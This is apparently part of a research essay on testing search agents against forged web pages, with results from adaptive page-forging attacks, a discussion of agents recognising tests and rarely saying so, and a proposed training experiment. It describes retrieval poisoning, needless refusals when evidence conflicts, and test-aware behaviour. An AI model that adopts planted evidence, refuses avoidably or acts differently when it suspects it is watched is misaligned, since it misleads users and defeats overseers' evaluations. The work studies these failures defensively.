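A fixed set of false pages can make a defense look stronger than it is, because attackers can change their methods. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, tested five models on three sets of 100 questions, using an attacker that revised its forged pages over three rounds. An agent could fail by treating a forged page as valid evidence or by refusing to answer because it could not resolve a contradiction between forged and genuine pages.

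The table averages the results over the five models and three question sets. The older method is a fixed attack that writes a forged page for each question. The models had no description of the attacks in round 1, but in round 3 their instructions described the attacks from round 2.

| Forged pages | Correct answers | Adopted forged evidence | Refused because of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | – | – |
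| Older method | 41.1% | 51.1% | 4.7% |
| Adaptive method, round 1 | 19.9% | 26.7% | 47.9% |
| Adaptive method, round 3 | 29.5% | 16.1% | 49.1% |

Adoption alone understates the harm of the adaptive attack. Its adoption rate was about half that of the older attack, but it also left the agents with half as many correct answers because they refused so often. In the attacked rows, an answer counted as correct only if the reasoning behind it didn't rely on the forged evidence, which is a stricter standard than ordinary accuracy.

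Refusing is better than repeating a forgery, and it's the right response if the agent has no way to settle the conflict. But the search results led to the right answer 82% of the time before the attacker added its pages to them, so many of these refusals were probably avoidable. Recording adoption, refusals and correct answers separately shows whether an agent has learned to settle conflicts or only to notice them.

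Defenses also looked better against the older attack. Telling the models about that attack lowered the combined rate of adoptions and refusals from 55.7% to 37.5%. Against the adaptive attack, the rate was still 60.5–64.9% after the models received a description of its latest version. A test of source skepticism should therefore report results both for a fixed set of falsehoods, which allows comparisons between agents, and for an attacker that gets several chances to adapt.

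### The answer and the reasoning

Scoring only an agent's reasoning can overstate its skepticism. The five models Kanaan and colleagues tested acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices they had just rated untrustworthy. With a warning, all five models' ratings better distinguished false notices from legitimate ones, but Qwen3-14B's rate of harmful actions fell only from 99% to 97%.

When *DeepStress* gave the search agent SpiqaDR only irrelevant pages, the agent wrote that its results were irrelevant in nearly 80% of the sampled reasoning steps on one question set and nearly all of them on the other. It still gave wrong answers to 52.2% of the questions. Search-R1 almost never expressed concern about its sources.

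Scoring only the final answer doesn't show whether an agent believed a false result or repeated it despite doubts, but the agent's searches can also provide evidence. The GPT systems and DR-Tulu searched for a particular site or source more often when pages looked untrustworthy, which suggests that they had noticed the problem whether or not they mentioned it.

Asking an agent to rate a source's credibility can change how it acts. When Kanaan and colleagues stopped asking models to rate each notice first, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, and from 29% to 48% for Gemini-3.6-Flash. Researchers should therefore let the agent finish its answer before asking it to rate the source, or ask a separate copy of the agent that isn't doing the task.

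### When an agent recognizes the test

An agent might doubt a source because it suspects a test, but trust the same source in ordinary use. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, testing by the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Searching an agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases.

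Test awareness also varies between models, so it could distort comparisons. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding assistants would sabotage safety research, and found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness of being tested than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither finding concerns false search results, and nobody has measured how much test awareness affects adoption rates.

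Recognizing the test could affect $c$ and $d'$ differently. An agent that generally suspects it is being tested would probably doubt every result, which would raise $c$ but not $d'$. An agent that can spot the planted pages would reject those and accept the rest, which would raise $d'$ just as better judgment would.

To check for general suspicion, researchers could run the same matched questions in two settings, once among a user's ordinary requests and once with a prompt that announces a test of source reliability. If $c$, $d'$ and the agent's response to source reliability are the same in both, awareness of the test probably matters little. If the agent is calibrated only after the announcement, its score in an obvious test is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

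Researchers could check whether planted pages are recognizable by showing a fresh copy of the model pairs of planted and genuine pages, without the question, and asking which page a researcher wrote. If the planted pages are not recognizable, the model should do no better than chance. Researchers could also test the agent on pages with errors nobody planted, such as news reports that their publishers later corrected. An agent that rejects planted errors but repeats equally detectable natural ones has probably learned to recognize planted pages.

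### A decisive experiment

The most useful experiment would train copies of one base model with search and change only the conditions that might affect trust. Researchers would plant false search results for 0%, 5% or 20% of the training questions. Some copies would be rewarded for exact match, while others would also lose a point for a wrong answer and get 0 for abstaining. GRPO would have to run without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division would largely cancel the penalty. Half the copies would train on a frozen corpus and half on live search, where software would insert the planted results among the real ones.

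This makes 12 conditions. Training five times in each, with different random seeds, would take 60 runs. Repetition matters because a habit may take hold in some runs and not in others. If it takes hold in half of them, the chance that all the runs in a condition turn out the same way is 25% with three runs and about 6% with five.

All the copies would train on the same questions, with answer keys that people had checked against primary records. Another search could always find true evidence. Half of the sources, recognizable by signs such as missing citations, would supply 90% of the planted falsehoods. In the 20% condition, those sources would be wrong 36% of the time and the others 4%. With live search, people would also check a sample of the real results, because some could be false even in the 0% condition, where researchers plant nothing.

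Each copy would take the same test before and after training, with the same prompt, which would allow it to abstain. The test would include 1,000 matched pairs of true and false results from sources at several levels of reliability, enough to make the difference in $d'$ between agents A and B nearly three standard errors. The main measure would be how much $c$ changes between reliable and unreliable sources, with abstentions recorded separately.

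The competing explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Exact match, 0% false | Exact match, 20% false | Penalty for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome reward itself teaches credulity | Responds less to source reliability | Also responds less | Little or no loss |
| Clean training data teach credulity | Responds less to source reliability | Responds more | Same pattern as exact match |
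| Training mainly removes abstention | Abstains less, with the same response to reliability | Same as with 0% | Keeps abstaining |
| Credulity comes from earlier training | Low response before and after | No clear change | No clear change |

The 5% condition would test whether agents must happen to doubt false results correctly a certain number of times before they learn to do it. Suppose there are 10,000 training questions with eight rollouts each, and 1% of the rollouts that receive a false result distrust it and find the truth. About 39 groups would then contain a success in the 5% condition, and about 155 in the 20% condition. In the key-and-hammer game, agents had even odds of learning to switch tools when 35 groups contained a success. If search training works similarly, some but not all of the five runs at 5% should learn to respond to reliability, and nearly all the runs at 20% should.

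Comparing live and frozen search at 0% would test whether agents learn doubt from the web's own errors. If they do, agents trained on live search should respond more to source reliability than those trained on frozen search, and the effect should be larger where the checked sample contains more errors. If the two groups respond equally, the natural errors may be too rare or too hard to recognize. Training a few more copies with answer keys taken from live pages would show whether the effect reverses when the keys share the pages' errors.
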